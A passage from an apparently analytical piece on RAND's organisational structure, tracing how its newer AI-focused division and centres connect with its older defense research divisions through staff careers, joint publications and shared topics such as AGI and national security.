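Mitre is the most important link. He was working on Wall Street on September 11, 2001, then left finance for national security and cofounded a private organization that studied terrorism. He spent more than a decade in senior Pentagon posts and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Just before joining RAND, he helped set up the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

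According to RAND, he directed NSRD's program on international security and defense policy, then became GER's first head and, in January 2026, RAND's chief research officer. He was more a Pentagon veteran than a RAND veteran, but he knew NSRD from running one of its programs and could explain the new division to defense sponsors in their own terms. Some researchers in the defense divisions may see his latest appointment as a link between their work and the new division's, and others as a sign of which subjects RAND's president prefers.

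Predd is a better example of a researcher who moved from RAND's older defense research to its newer technology work. Before he led the center on AGI, he worked with Alkire and others on a 2020 study of space mission reliability for the Air Force. Henry Willis, who heads biorisk and resilience at CAST, is also a longtime RAND researcher.

Staff who hold more than one post are another connection. RAND lists Ismael Arciniegas Rueda as a senior economist, a professor at its graduate school and CAST's lead on AI and energy. RAND's matrix is supposed to work this way, but his example is weaker evidence of a link with the defense divisions because his listed posts do not span two research divisions.

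Narayanan's career is an example of full integration at RAND. She held management posts at the Army's Arroyo Center and at Project AIR FORCE before she led NSRD, according to RAND (2026). She also did research for the departments of Homeland Security and Energy. GER may be too new for many people to have had such careers there. Of its two best-known center directors, Predd came from within RAND and Nevo came from Google.

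### Integration or separate groups?

TASP's work is most closely integrated with RAND's older defense research in the study of how AGI might affect war and competition between states. Strategists and engineers write together, applying RAND's old methods to a subject that the AI risk community took up early. Outsiders also contribute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, had Mitre and Predd among its editors and Mueller among its contributors. In May 2025, Alstott joined Mitre and Predd to present the five problems, according to Harvard Law School's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). At that event, the founding director of TASP and a former NSRD program director made the same case to the public.

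CAST's technical work is further from the defense divisions. Guerra said its biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts are all "under one roof." This is convenient for a study of AI and biological weapons, but it gives CAST less reason to borrow people from elsewhere at RAND. CAST still borrows some, though RAND does not say how many.

Two early links may also have weakened, since the later fellowship notices don't mention client work and the 2026 report on AI agents doesn't mention NSRD.

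Some separation is useful because a center that had to please the Pentagon would find it harder to study a private company's security, and because defense researchers can continue their work without taking a position on human extinction. The drawbacks are greatest where the defense divisions' classified work is relevant to CAST's subjects. Mitre can encourage the two groups to work together, but he can't decide what the Pentagon will commission or what donors will support.
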